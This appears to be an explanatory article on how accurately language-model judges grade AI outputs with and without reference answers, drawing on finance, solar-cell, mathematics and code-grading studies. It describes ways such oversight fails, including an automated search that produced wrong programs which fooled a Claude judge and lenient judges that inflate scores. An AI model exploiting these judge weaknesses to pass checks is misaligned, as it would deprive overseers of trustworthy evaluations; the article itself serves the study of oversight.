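# How Much AI Oversight Quality Depends on Access to Reference Answers

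## What a reference answer is and how a judge's accuracy is measured

Overseeing an AI system consists largely of checking whether its output, such as a proof, a contract summary or a piece of code, is good enough. The checker can be a person or another program, and since about 2023 developers have increasingly used language models, which read quickly and cost little. Both human and model checkers often work from a reference answer, a response to the same question that people have already accepted as correct, much as teachers use a mark scheme. School tests and most of the benchmarks on which developers compare models come with reference answers, but much of the work that people now give AI systems, such as writing a legal memo, does not. It is far from obvious how much worse checkers do without them.

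An accounting problem from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference. It is one of 160 business and finance questions that financial analysts wrote, with answers, for the paper. Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from April 1st 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end. The task is to work out what her accounts should show for the year to December 31st 2023 under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. Suppose a model answers that the expense is $9,000 and that, since Abigail has paid only $3,000, she must accrue (record as owed) another $6,000.

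A judge with only the question and the model's answer has to recognize that telephones count as low-value assets, which qualify for a simplified treatment. It then has to spread the whole rent evenly over two years, take nine months of it and subtract the first payment. The model instead took nine-twelfths of the $12,000 due in the first twelve months, which looks reasonable. The analysts' answer shows that $21,000 over two years is $10,500 a year, nine months of that is $7,875, and the accrual is $4,875. With that answer, the judge can compare $9,000 with $7,875 and fail the model's answer without doing any accounting.

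### What the judge has to go on

The judge is whoever decides whether an output is acceptable, and an "LLM judge" is a large language model that does this. The candidate is the model or person whose answer the judge is reading. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the usual arrangement as a function, v = LLM(q, r, c), where the judge receives a question q, a reference answer r and a candidate answer c, and returns a verdict v. Without r, the judge has to supply whatever r contained from its own knowledge. A key is the set of reference answers for a whole test.

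A judge can also be given other material, either alongside the reference or instead of it. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, used a generic rubric, with the same six yes/no questions for every response, on whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings and took account of cultural cues. A generic rubric directs the judge's attention but contains no facts about the case. An item-specific rubric is written for one question. For Abigail's lease, it might give a point for spreading the rent, a point for counting nine months and a point for the accrual. If one of the criteria includes the figure $7,875, the rubric contains the reference answer.

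A graded example is an answer paired with the score it deserves, such as a solution marked 6 out of 10 because it has the right expense but forgets the accrual. The judge learns from it how severe to be, but learns little about the facts of the next question. Source material is the documents, data or instructions that the output was supposed to respect, which here would be the lease and the text of IFRS 16. It may contain everything the judge needs, but the judge still has to find the relevant parts and work out the answer.

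### How closely the task fixes the answer

The usefulness of a reference answer depends partly on how many other answers would be just as good. A sum has only one correct value, and a judge that can add can produce the reference unaided. A short factual answer can be written in several ways, so the quiz dataset TriviaQA lists acceptable short answers for each question. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used this dataset to test LLM judges. A theorem can have many proofs that share hardly a line, so a reference proof shows only one of them, although each step of any other proof is still either valid or invalid.

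Correct professional documents can differ in wording, order and some of their substance. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built from German public law exams, gives its LLM judges a reference solution for every case, but notes that legally adequate solutions can look quite different from it. A judge who marked down every departure from the reference would often be wrong. Good essays can vary even more, since the marker is also scoring the quality of the argument. The extreme case is a research judgment, such as whether an experiment is worth running, for which an accepted answer may arrive years later or never.

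A task's position on this scale affects how well judges do even without a reference answer. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, without seeing a solution, ranked answers to structured mathematical physics questions much as human markers did, with a correlation of 0.845.

Even when a question has one correct answer, the judge may be unable to work it out. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) uses 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, with answers that a program computes from 45,441 device records. The median efficiency of a class of cell has one correct value, but a judge given eight passages from the literature cannot work it out, because it depends on papers the judge has not seen. On questions like these, the reference answer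 gives the judge a fact it lacks, whereas for a legal essay it gives one example of an acceptable answer.

### From verdicts to numbers

In single grading, the judge reads one answer and passes or fails it, or gives it a mark. In pairwise grading, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. Krumdick and colleagues used both methods. Each of their pairs contained one correct and one incorrect response, and the judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed. If its choice changed, they counted a tie. Pairwise grading tends to be easier, and random guessing already gets half the pairs right. It is also a problem for oversight because, outside an experiment, both answers may be wrong and the judge still picks one as better.

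In single grading, a judge has two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it fails. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers passed and the share of wrong answers failed, so both kinds of answer count equally even when one is more common.

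If a candidate gives 1,000 answers and 300 are right, its true score is 30%. Suppose two judges each pass 95% of the right answers, but the lenient judge also passes 40% of the wrong answers, while the strict judge passes only 5% of them.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed, of 300 | 285 | 285 |
| Wrong answers passed, of 700 | 280 | 35 |
| Score the judge reports | 56.5% | 32.0% |
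| Accuracy | 70.5% | 95.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 95.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.88 |

The lenient judge nearly doubles the candidate's score, although a researcher who knew both of the judge's error rates could calculate the true score of 30%. The judge's accuracy is 70.5%, barely higher than the 70% it would get by failing every answer in this set.

Cohen's kappa is meant to expose that. It compares the agreement a judge achieves with the agreement it would reach by luck:

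κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given the share of answers the judge passes and the share that are right. The lenient judge passes 56.5% of answers, and 30% are right. If its verdicts were unrelated to the truth, it would correctly pass 0.565 × 0.30 = 0.1695 of the answers and correctly fail 0.435 × 0.70 = 0.3045, which makes pₑ = 0.474. Kappa is then (0.705 − 0.474) / (1 − 0.474), or 0.44. For the strict judge, pₑ is 0.572 and kappa is 0.88. The judge that fails everything has a kappa of 0.

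*Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, provides a real table of this kind. Its LLM judge and its human raters both passed 61.2% of GPT-4o's answers and both failed 27.1%. The judge failed 10.8% that the humans passed, and passed 0.9% that the humans failed. Agreement is therefore 88.3%. Treating the human verdicts as the truth, the false acceptance rate is 0.9 out of 28.0, about 3%, and the false rejection rate is 10.8 out of 72.0, or 15%. Kappa is about 0.74. Because the judge is stricter than the human raters, it gives GPT-4o a score of 62.1%, while they would give it 72.0%. Thakur and colleagues had found the same problem with older models, where judges that agreed with humans more than 90% of the time could still misstate a score by over 10 points.

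Whether that matters depends on what the score is for. A judge that underrates every system by the same amount gets every score wrong but can still identify the best system. In the same experiments, a simple program that only checked whether the reference string appeared in the answer agreed with humans far less than the best judges did. It still ranked the nine candidate models in almost exactly the same order as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

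Kappa also has weaknesses. It changes with the share of right answers, even if the judge behaves the same way. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were right instead of 300, the lenient judge's kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.55. This makes kappas from different test sets hard to compare. Thakur and colleagues replaced kappa with Scott's pi, a similar statistic that computes chance agreement from the average of the two pass rates and would give the lenient judge 0.40 instead of 0.44. No such statistic works well when nearly all verdicts are the same. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated responses to requests for advice and for automated decisions into five languages, and asked each judge about every version. When asked whether the response was a refusal, Gemma-3-27B gave matching verdicts 99.89% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.00. There were almost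 no refusals, so the matching verdicts were little evidence that the judge could recognize one. When a study reports the two error rates, they are usually more informative than any single coefficient.

### Judges who agree and are wrong

The Gemma result concerns reliability, which is how closely repeated or independent scores of the same work agree, whether or not they are right. Reliability is easy to measure because it doesn't require correct answers, so people are tempted to use it as a substitute for accuracy. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

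Agreement between different judges is somewhat better evidence, though weaker than it appears. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, altered a number in each, and asked three small models from different developers whether the claims were true. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of 214 altered claims that GPT-4o, a stronger model, had caught. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 5%. A supervisor who investigates only when judges disagree would never check these claims. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference text for each claim, the models did not unanimously accept any altered claim.

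Larger samples of opinion have the same problem if the opinions share a cause. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a different type of judging model made 84 confident errors, and the median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

### Measuring accuracy without a key

Someone has to know the right answer to tell whether a judge without a reference answer has made an error. Researchers work around this in two ways.

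One way to measure how accurately a judge grades without a key is to use questions that have one and hide it from the judge. Han and colleagues collected 4,530 answers to their solar cell questions from six systems and had the same judges grade them under three conditions: with the key, with the passages and database queries that the answering system had used, and with only the question and answer. Since the judge and the answers stay the same, any change in the error rates comes from what the judge could see. For Claude Opus 5.5, kappa was 0.98 with the key and 0.56 with only the question and answer.

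The design also reveals errors that don't show in the overall score. Given the passages and queries, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that 20.8% of the answers were right, close to the true figure of 20.4%. But it failed a third of the right answers and passed 8.9% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were about four times as common, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, with roughly 310 right answers failed and 320 wrong answers passed.

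The results of a withheld-key experiment depend on the accuracy of its key. Han and colleagues found that six of their 755 computed answers relied on doubtful device records, but excluding them changed kappa by at most 0.005. A limitation that is harder to address is that the method needs questions with known answers, and these mostly allow little variation in what counts as correct. A judge's performance on medians and lease expenses therefore provides some indirect evidence of how it would do on a legal memo.

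The other way is to compare the judge with a panel of experts. On trivia this works nearly as well as an answer key, because people rarely disagree about whether an answer matches. It quickly gets harder on other material. Krumdick and colleagues had three graders mark every response and dropped the 14% on which the graders reached no usable consensus, so their results describe judges only on the clearer cases. The graders also saw the reference answer and were told to mark as if it were correct, so agreeing with them is close to agreeing with the reference as an expert would apply it.

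For essays, there may be no consensus to compare a judge's score with. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave the 1 thought the candidate had left out the decisive provision. Three LLM judges gave the same answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5, close to the examiners' average of 5.3, a mark none of them gave. The models were all far too generous if the examiner who gave the 1 was right about the law, and too harsh if the other two were right, but the scores alone are not enough to determine who was right.

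## How a correct reference answer changes the judge's task

Without a reference answer, a judge has to work out its own answer to the question, at least roughly, and then compare the candidate's answer with it. With a correct reference answer, the judge only has to make the comparison.

Reference answers help human judges in the same way. The two people who marked GPT-4o's answers about statutes for *Beyond Case Law* did not need specialist legal knowledge, because they had the official answer and the relevant documents for every question. Their independent verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.88.

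### Questions the judge can and cannot solve

A simple formula shows what this means for a judge without references. Let s be the share of questions the judge can solve, a its accuracy when it grades answers to those questions, and b its accuracy on the rest. Then:

accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)·b

The value of a is normally high, but it is below 1 because judges make careless mistakes and because a persuasive wrong answer can mislead a judge that would have solved the question correctly by itself. The value of b depends on what the judge does when it can't solve the question. If half the answers are right, guessing gives b = 0.5, and so does passing every answer. A judge can do somewhat better because some mistakes, such as a negative price or a step that contradicts the one before it, can be spotted without knowing the answer.

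The judge can also do worse than guessing. Suppose it works out a wrong answer and passes only the answers that match. It will fail every right answer, and the only wrong answers it correctly fails will be those that don't share its mistake. If half the answers are right and 30% of the wrong ones share the judge's mistake, b is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35.

The table gives results for an example judge with a = 0.95 and b = 0.55 that is 95% accurate on all questions when it has a reference. It covers an easy test, where the judge can solve 80% of the questions, and a hard one, where it can solve 30%.

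| | Easy test (s = 0.8) | Hard test (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of solved questions | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 |
| Contribution of unsolved questions | 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11 | 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385 |
| Accuracy without a reference | 87% | 67% |
| Accuracy with a reference | 95% | 95% |

Without references, the judge loses 8 points on the easy test and 28 on the hard test. It loses 40 points on the questions it can't solve in both tests, but the easy test contains few of them. A developer who ran only the easy test might therefore reasonably decide that references aren't worth paying for. This is a problem for oversight because people most want a second opinion on difficult work, where the judge is likely to be able to solve only a small share of the questions.

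### The finance experiment

Krumdick and colleagues tested this account directly. They used the same models as candidates and judges, so they knew whether the judge could answer each question.

The analysts spent about an hour writing and checking each of the 160 finance questions and its answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. After excluding cases on which the human graders reached no consensus, the researchers had 1,036 responses for single grading and 604 pairs.

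Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each could reason before giving a verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict from five runs. In the three main conditions, the judge had no reference, an answer it had written itself, or a human expert's answer. The judges varied a lot in what they could solve. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly, and Yi 1.5 34B answered 36.3%. Llama 3.3 70B answered 85% of the MT-Bench questions correctly but 46.3% of the finance questions, so for that judge the two sets resembled the easy and hard tests in the example.

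The table shows kappa with the human experts in pairwise grading, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly as a candidate.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
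| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly, and Phi-4 did slightly worse than chance on them. A human reference recovered most of the loss. Using the judge's own answer as the reference helped on questions it could solve, but made no difference or slightly hurt on the others, as expected if the judge was comparing candidates with a wrong solution. Human references also helped on questions the judge could solve, though less, so a judge that can solve a question won't necessarily grade it well.

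Single grading showed the same pattern with lower figures. On questions GPT-4o had failed, its kappa was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with a human one. On questions it had answered correctly, kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.59 with one. With a reference, GPT-4o agreed with the experts more on the questions it had failed, probably because the mix of right and wrong responses differed between the two groups, which affects kappa. F1 combines the share of passed answers that are right with the share of right answers that pass, and it was almost equal for the two groups, at 0.84 and 0.86.

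Giving a judge a reference helped more than using a better judge. In single grading across all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest of the five judges, reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without them. In the pairwise test, some judges without references did no better than simple programs that counted the words an answer shared with the experts' answer.

There are reasons for caution about the exact numbers. GPT-4o failed relatively few questions, so its figures on them have a margin of about 0.14 either way in single grading. When Krumdick and colleagues reworded the instructions, its kappa on those questions was 0.10 without a reference and 0.67 with one. Judges with the human reference also had an advantage because the graders had used it too. None of this seems large enough to explain a gap of half a point of kappa.

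A more important limitation is that all five judges date from 2024. Current models can solve far more finance questions of this kind, which raises s and should shrink the average loss. The split between solved and unsolved questions is more likely to hold for current models, as the drop in Claude Opus 5.5's kappa on the solar cell questions suggests.

### Correct references and human references

A human reference differs from a judge's own answer because a person wrote it and because it is correct. To separate these two differences, Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges GPT-4o's answers as references, using only the questions where the experts had confirmed that those answers were correct. They also tested random references, which were answers to other questions, and wrong references, which were the expert's answers with a fact or reasoning step altered to change the conclusion but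 keep the style.

| Reference | Kappa, all these questions | Kappa, questions the judge had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, confirmed correct | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The difference between human references and confirmed GPT-4o references is within the margin of error, and some of it may come from the graders having seen the human version. The difference between correct and wrong references is much larger, so a reference's correctness seems to matter far more than who wrote it. This is useful because an expert can usually check a model's answer faster than write one.

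Overall, a wrong reference was worse than none on these questions. Judges with a wrong reference failed many right answers and passed few wrong ones. A judge that followed such a reference strictly would have failed nearly everything and had a kappa of about 0. The judges did slightly better than that, mostly by accident, for instance by claiming that a response agreed with the reference when it did not. Occasionally a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and graded the response correctly anyway. Random references did little harm overall, presumably because a judge can see that the reference answers a different question, such as one about bond prices when the question is about a lease.

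Wrong references also occur by accident. MT-Bench supplies reference answers, written by GPT-4, for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning, which they corrected before running their own experiment. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference has a missing minus sign, which leads to an area of 0 and the false conclusion that the three points lie on a line. The area is 3, so a judge that trusted the reference would mark every correct answer wrong.

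On average, the judges passed more wrong responses when grading their own work than when grading other models' work. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or had written its own. This fits the earlier calculation, since a model grading its own work is likely to repeat its original mistake. Human references reduced the gap and both kinds of error.

### Solving the question before reading the answer

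Zheng and colleagues noticed a related problem in 2023, when GPT-4 misjudged answers to elementary math problems that it could solve when asked separately. The wrong answers it was judging misled it, and it sometimes repeated their mistakes in its own working.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested two ways to reduce GPT-4's errors in grading mathematics answers. GPT-4 compared answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten questions. It saw each pair in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts per condition. With the ordinary instructions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 cases. When the instructions told it to solve the question before grading, it did so in 6. The researchers also had GPT-4 solve each question in a separate session, without seeing the candidate answers. When they gave it that solution as a reference for grading,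 it accepted a wrong answer in 3 cases.

Twenty verdicts from an early model are weak evidence, but the design is informative. The reference contained nothing that GPT-4 couldn't have produced itself, so the improvement must have come from working out the answer without seeing the candidates' answers. This raised *a* in the formula. It didn't help with questions GPT-4 couldn't solve, and the same kind of procedure produced the faulty triangle reference.

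Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, shows both effects with more recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 graded short Python programs, and an automated search kept the programs that scored best and produced more like them. One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 wrong programs received high scores. A typical one merged the range 1–2 with the range 3–4, which do not touch. Opus described what the faulty line did and cited it as a reason for full marks. When Gozel asked Opus to write the program itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts, and the same misunderstanding appeared in its own code.

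Gozel then made the judge, Opus, write its own solution and commit to it before grading. On the merging task, no wrong program got a high score in either run, because Opus's solution happened to be correct. On a second task, reading durations such as "2h 30m" from text, its solution was wrong, and the number of wrong programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75.

There were only four tasks, and two were so easy that nothing went wrong under any condition, so the counts mean little by themselves. They do illustrate that s depends on both the judge and the task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the merging task in all three attempts, and the search fooled it with only 4 of 96 programs. Gozel recommends asking a judge to attempt the questions before relying on it, and the 12 attempts needed for each judge cost at most 15 pence. Marking those attempts requires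 an independent check of correctness, in this case a set of hidden tests.

### How easy comparison is

The account so far depends on comparing two answers being much easier than answering a question. Several experiments have tested this on larger sets of questions.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with a reference answer, one right response and one wrong one. At least two people checked each response. Twelve models graded the responses with and without the references. Eleven were between 6 and 19 percentage points less accurate without them, and the twelfth, a tiny model, scored below 50% either way. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, which would be expected if it could solve 63% of the questions, graded those with 95.8% accuracy and guessed on the others. With references, Qwen3-1.7B scored 81.1%,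 slightly above the 80.2% that Qwen3-235B, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters, scored without them.

The difference is similar on harder mathematics. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain that a judge without a reference has to decide whether a response belongs to the set of all correct answers to a question. A judge with a reference only has to decide whether the response means the same as the reference, which they call answer matching. They used both methods to grade a model's answers to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and compared the verdicts with those of a program that checks whether mathematical expressions are equivalent. Agreement with the program, measured by Scott's pi, was 0.72 for DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) without references and 0.98 with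 them. Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.97 with references.

Chandak and colleagues also looked at which mistakes judges made without references on two sets of science and general knowledge questions. For DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 80% of the errors were false acceptances. So when these judges couldn't settle a question, they seem to have mostly accepted the candidate's answer. False acceptances are usually the worse mistake for oversight, because someone will look again at a wrongly rejected answer but may never recheck a wrongly accepted one.

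Comparing a response with a reference answer is easy enough that it doesn't require a conventional chatbot. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained only for this task. It is an encoder, which classifies text but does not write it, and has only 210 million parameters. It was trained on about a million sets of a question, a candidate's response and a reference, with verdicts from a larger model. The encoder then graded responses from 36 models on 15 tests. It agreed with the larger model's verdicts 97.7% of the time on multiple-choice questions, 93.9% on mathematics and 89.2% on questions about a passage of text. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it did as well as Qwen3-14B, a general model about 70 times its size.

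Another version of the judge was trained with only the response and the reference, without the question. Its accuracy was 97.3% on multiple choice, unchanged at 93.9% on mathematics, and 84.2% on the passages. A judge can't solve a question it isn't given, so nearly all of this accuracy must come from comparing the response with the reference. The passages are the exception because the judge sometimes needs the text to tell whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

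A model produced the verdicts used as ground truth in this experiment, though people who checked 3,212 of them agreed 97.5% of the time. All the questions were in English and had objectively checkable answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not test the encoder on summaries, translations or code.

### Where comparison still fails

Even with a correct reference, some comparisons are hard. Yan and colleagues built a second set from 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. Since 709 of the responses were wrong, a judge that marked every response wrong would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%. Qwen3-32B scored 71.8%, but it was at a disadvantage because it was one of the five judges whose disagreements defined the set. The best score was 87.9%, shared by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a 32-billion-parameter model trained specifically for comparison. A specialist model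 with 3 billion parameters scored 84.6%, 12 points above GPT-4o.

Many of the errors came from answers that were equivalent to the reference but looked different. Judges marked responses wrong for listing the right values in another order or leaving an algebraic expression unsimplified. On the ordinary set, GPT-4o graded 94.8% of numerical answers correctly but only 78.1% of equations. These mistakes also affect training. When Yan and colleagues used various judges to reward a small model for correct mathematics, the judges that compared answers well clearly improved the model, while poor ones could leave it worse than before.

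Incomplete answers are also hard to judge, because how much detail an answer needs is partly a matter of judgment, and a reference doesn't settle it. The LLM judge in *Beyond Case Law*, for instance, failed some answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer. Fuller instructions might settle the question by listing which details are essential.

Judges also don't always stick to the comparison. *Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones, wrote candidate answers to match each version, and told the judge to grade by the reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in following the reference was 98.5% with the original answers and 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements. It often failed a candidate answer that matched the reference because it believed both were wrong. When the replacement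 was an answer the judge itself believed, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared.

Some of these replacements were absurd, such as naming someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper, and a judge that rejects them isn't necessarily a bad judge. But a reference can also be right when the judge's knowledge is out of date, and rejecting it then causes errors. Newer models are much less likely to reject a reference that contradicts their own knowledge. GPT-5's score fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same test. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help, since the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B fell to 49.3%, while the version that reasons at length fell only to 85.2%.

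Comparing an answer with a reference works only if the reference covers all the right answers. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions in their science and general knowledge sets because, without the multiple-choice options, the questions were too vague or had several correct answers. They point out that for some tasks it is easier to check an answer directly. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, there are endless correct networks. Comparing a candidate's network with one of them is laborious and unnecessary, because the judge can just look for a loop. The same is true of proofs and computer programs, and for programs, running the code is often a better check than comparing it with any reference solution.

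## Judging correctness without a reference answer

Since the finance experiment, researchers have tested other judges without a reference, again on questions that have a right answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) did so in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first measured each judge's knowledge of the task, then had it grade answers with and without a reference, varying where the reference appeared in the instructions.

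Without a reference, the judges tended to pass wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of their verdicts, depending on the setting. Kranti and Vajjala compared a sample of the verdicts with human annotations and found that the reversals generally agreed with the human view, so most were probably corrections. A judge that needed 85% of its verdicts corrected must have done much worse than guessing, for instance by passing nearly every answer from a candidate that was mostly wrong.

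Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them. This matters especially outside English, where models are often weaker and human checks are scarce. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that researchers tended to trust LLM judges too readily in such settings and usually relied on only one judge.

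### A current judge on the solar cell questions

The solar cell experiment by Han and colleagues gives the most detailed figures for a current model. They compared Claude Opus 5.5 with two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

| Judge | Reference shown | Agreement with the key | Kappa | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Score reported |
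|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 99.4% | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 84.9% | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 88.4% | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 55.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 85.0% | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 49.2% | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Without the reference, Opus's agreement was 84.9%, only 5.3 points above the 79.6% that a judge would have scored by failing every answer. The error rates imply that Opus passed about 640 right answers and 400 wrong ones, so only 62% of the answers it passed were right. With the reference, the figure is over 99%.

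The loss was largest on questions that compare two materials or ask for a trend over several years. Opus's kappa on these was at most 0.09 without the reference and at least 0.90 with it. To answer them, a judge would need medians from hundreds of papers. But Opus also passed 35% of the wrong answers to questions about a single paper. A solar cell paper usually reports many devices, including control cells that the researchers never meant to perform well. If the candidate quotes a control cell's efficiency instead of the best cell's, the number still looks reasonable.

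The judges also ranked the systems less accurately without a reference. Opus put the six systems in the right order with the reference, but without it the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect match) fell to 0.73. Without it, both Qwen judges ranked the worst system first. That system answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time, but Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of the system's wrong answers as correct and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%.

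### Why some judges are lenient and others strict

Judges are more often too lenient than too strict. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that all the judges it tested recognized correct answers well but incorrect ones poorly, so they overstated the candidates' scores. Opus 5.5 was too strict on the solar cell questions, failing nearly a third of the right answers and passing only a ninth of the wrong ones.

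Without a reference answer, a judge has more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether it tends to pass wrong answers or fail right ones depends partly on how much doubt it tolerates before failing an answer, which differs between models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), several judges graded solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. When the judges saw only the problem and the solution, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash tended to pass wrong solutions, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to fail correct ones.

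How well a judge does without a reference also depends on how plausible the answers look. One of the six solar cell systems could query the database of device records and compute a statistic directly. It was by far the best, with 52.6% of its answers right. It made mistakes such as taking a mean instead of a median, or using a filter that let in the wrong type of cell, and the resulting answers read just like correct ones. Without the reference, Opus passed 46.6% of this system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched the text of papers. It gave the database system a score of 66.4%, which implies that it failed only about 16% of the system's right answers. Opus may have been stricter with the text-search systems because it doubted sweeping claims that cited only a few papers, even when the number happened to be right, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

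The effect on a candidate's score depends on the mix of answers as well. If p is the share of answers that are right, then:

reported score = p × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate

Opus rejected correct answers at a higher rate than it accepted wrong ones, but it slightly overstated the score because wrong answers were four times as common as correct ones. With the same error rates, it would have understated the score if more than about 27% of the answers had been correct. Subtracting a fixed number of points to correct for a judge's leniency is therefore risky, because both the error rates and the share of correct answers can change from one candidate to the next.

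### Scores that vary and bunch together

Many developers ask a judge for a score, such as 7 out of 10, instead of a pass or fail. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works without references. They took 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had 12 open models from 2024 and 2025 rate every response ten times.

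When judges scored the same response repeatedly, the most consistent ones gave it their most frequent score in only 70% to 80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40% to 50%. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Some judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses seem strong when a judge reads them in isolation.

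Ties are common when scores bunch together. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in 42.5%. A ten-point scale reduced ties to 27.1%. Ties are a problem for a developer who wants to pick the best of several answers, or to reward a model in training for small improvements.

A simple way to fix part of the problem is to average the scores a judge model might give, weighted by their probabilities. Before the model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. If it gives 60% to an 8, 30% to a 7 and 10% to a 9, the weighted average is 7.8. This average is the same on every run and seldom produces a tie. Girrbach and colleagues found that such methods matched or beat ordinary scores at picking the preferred response, by up to 5 percentage points on average. These methods use more of the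 information in the judge's probabilities, but they don't add knowledge that the judge lacks.

Pass/fail verdicts from newer judges are steadier. When Han and colleagues had 300 of their answers graded again without the reference, 97.3% of the verdicts stayed the same, though many of these were wrong both times.

### How far stronger judges have come

The best evidence that references are becoming less necessary comes from JudgeBench, a 2024 test in which a judge must pick the objectively correct response from a pair without a reference. According to *JuICE* (2026), a later benchmark for judges, GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing when JudgeBench was new.

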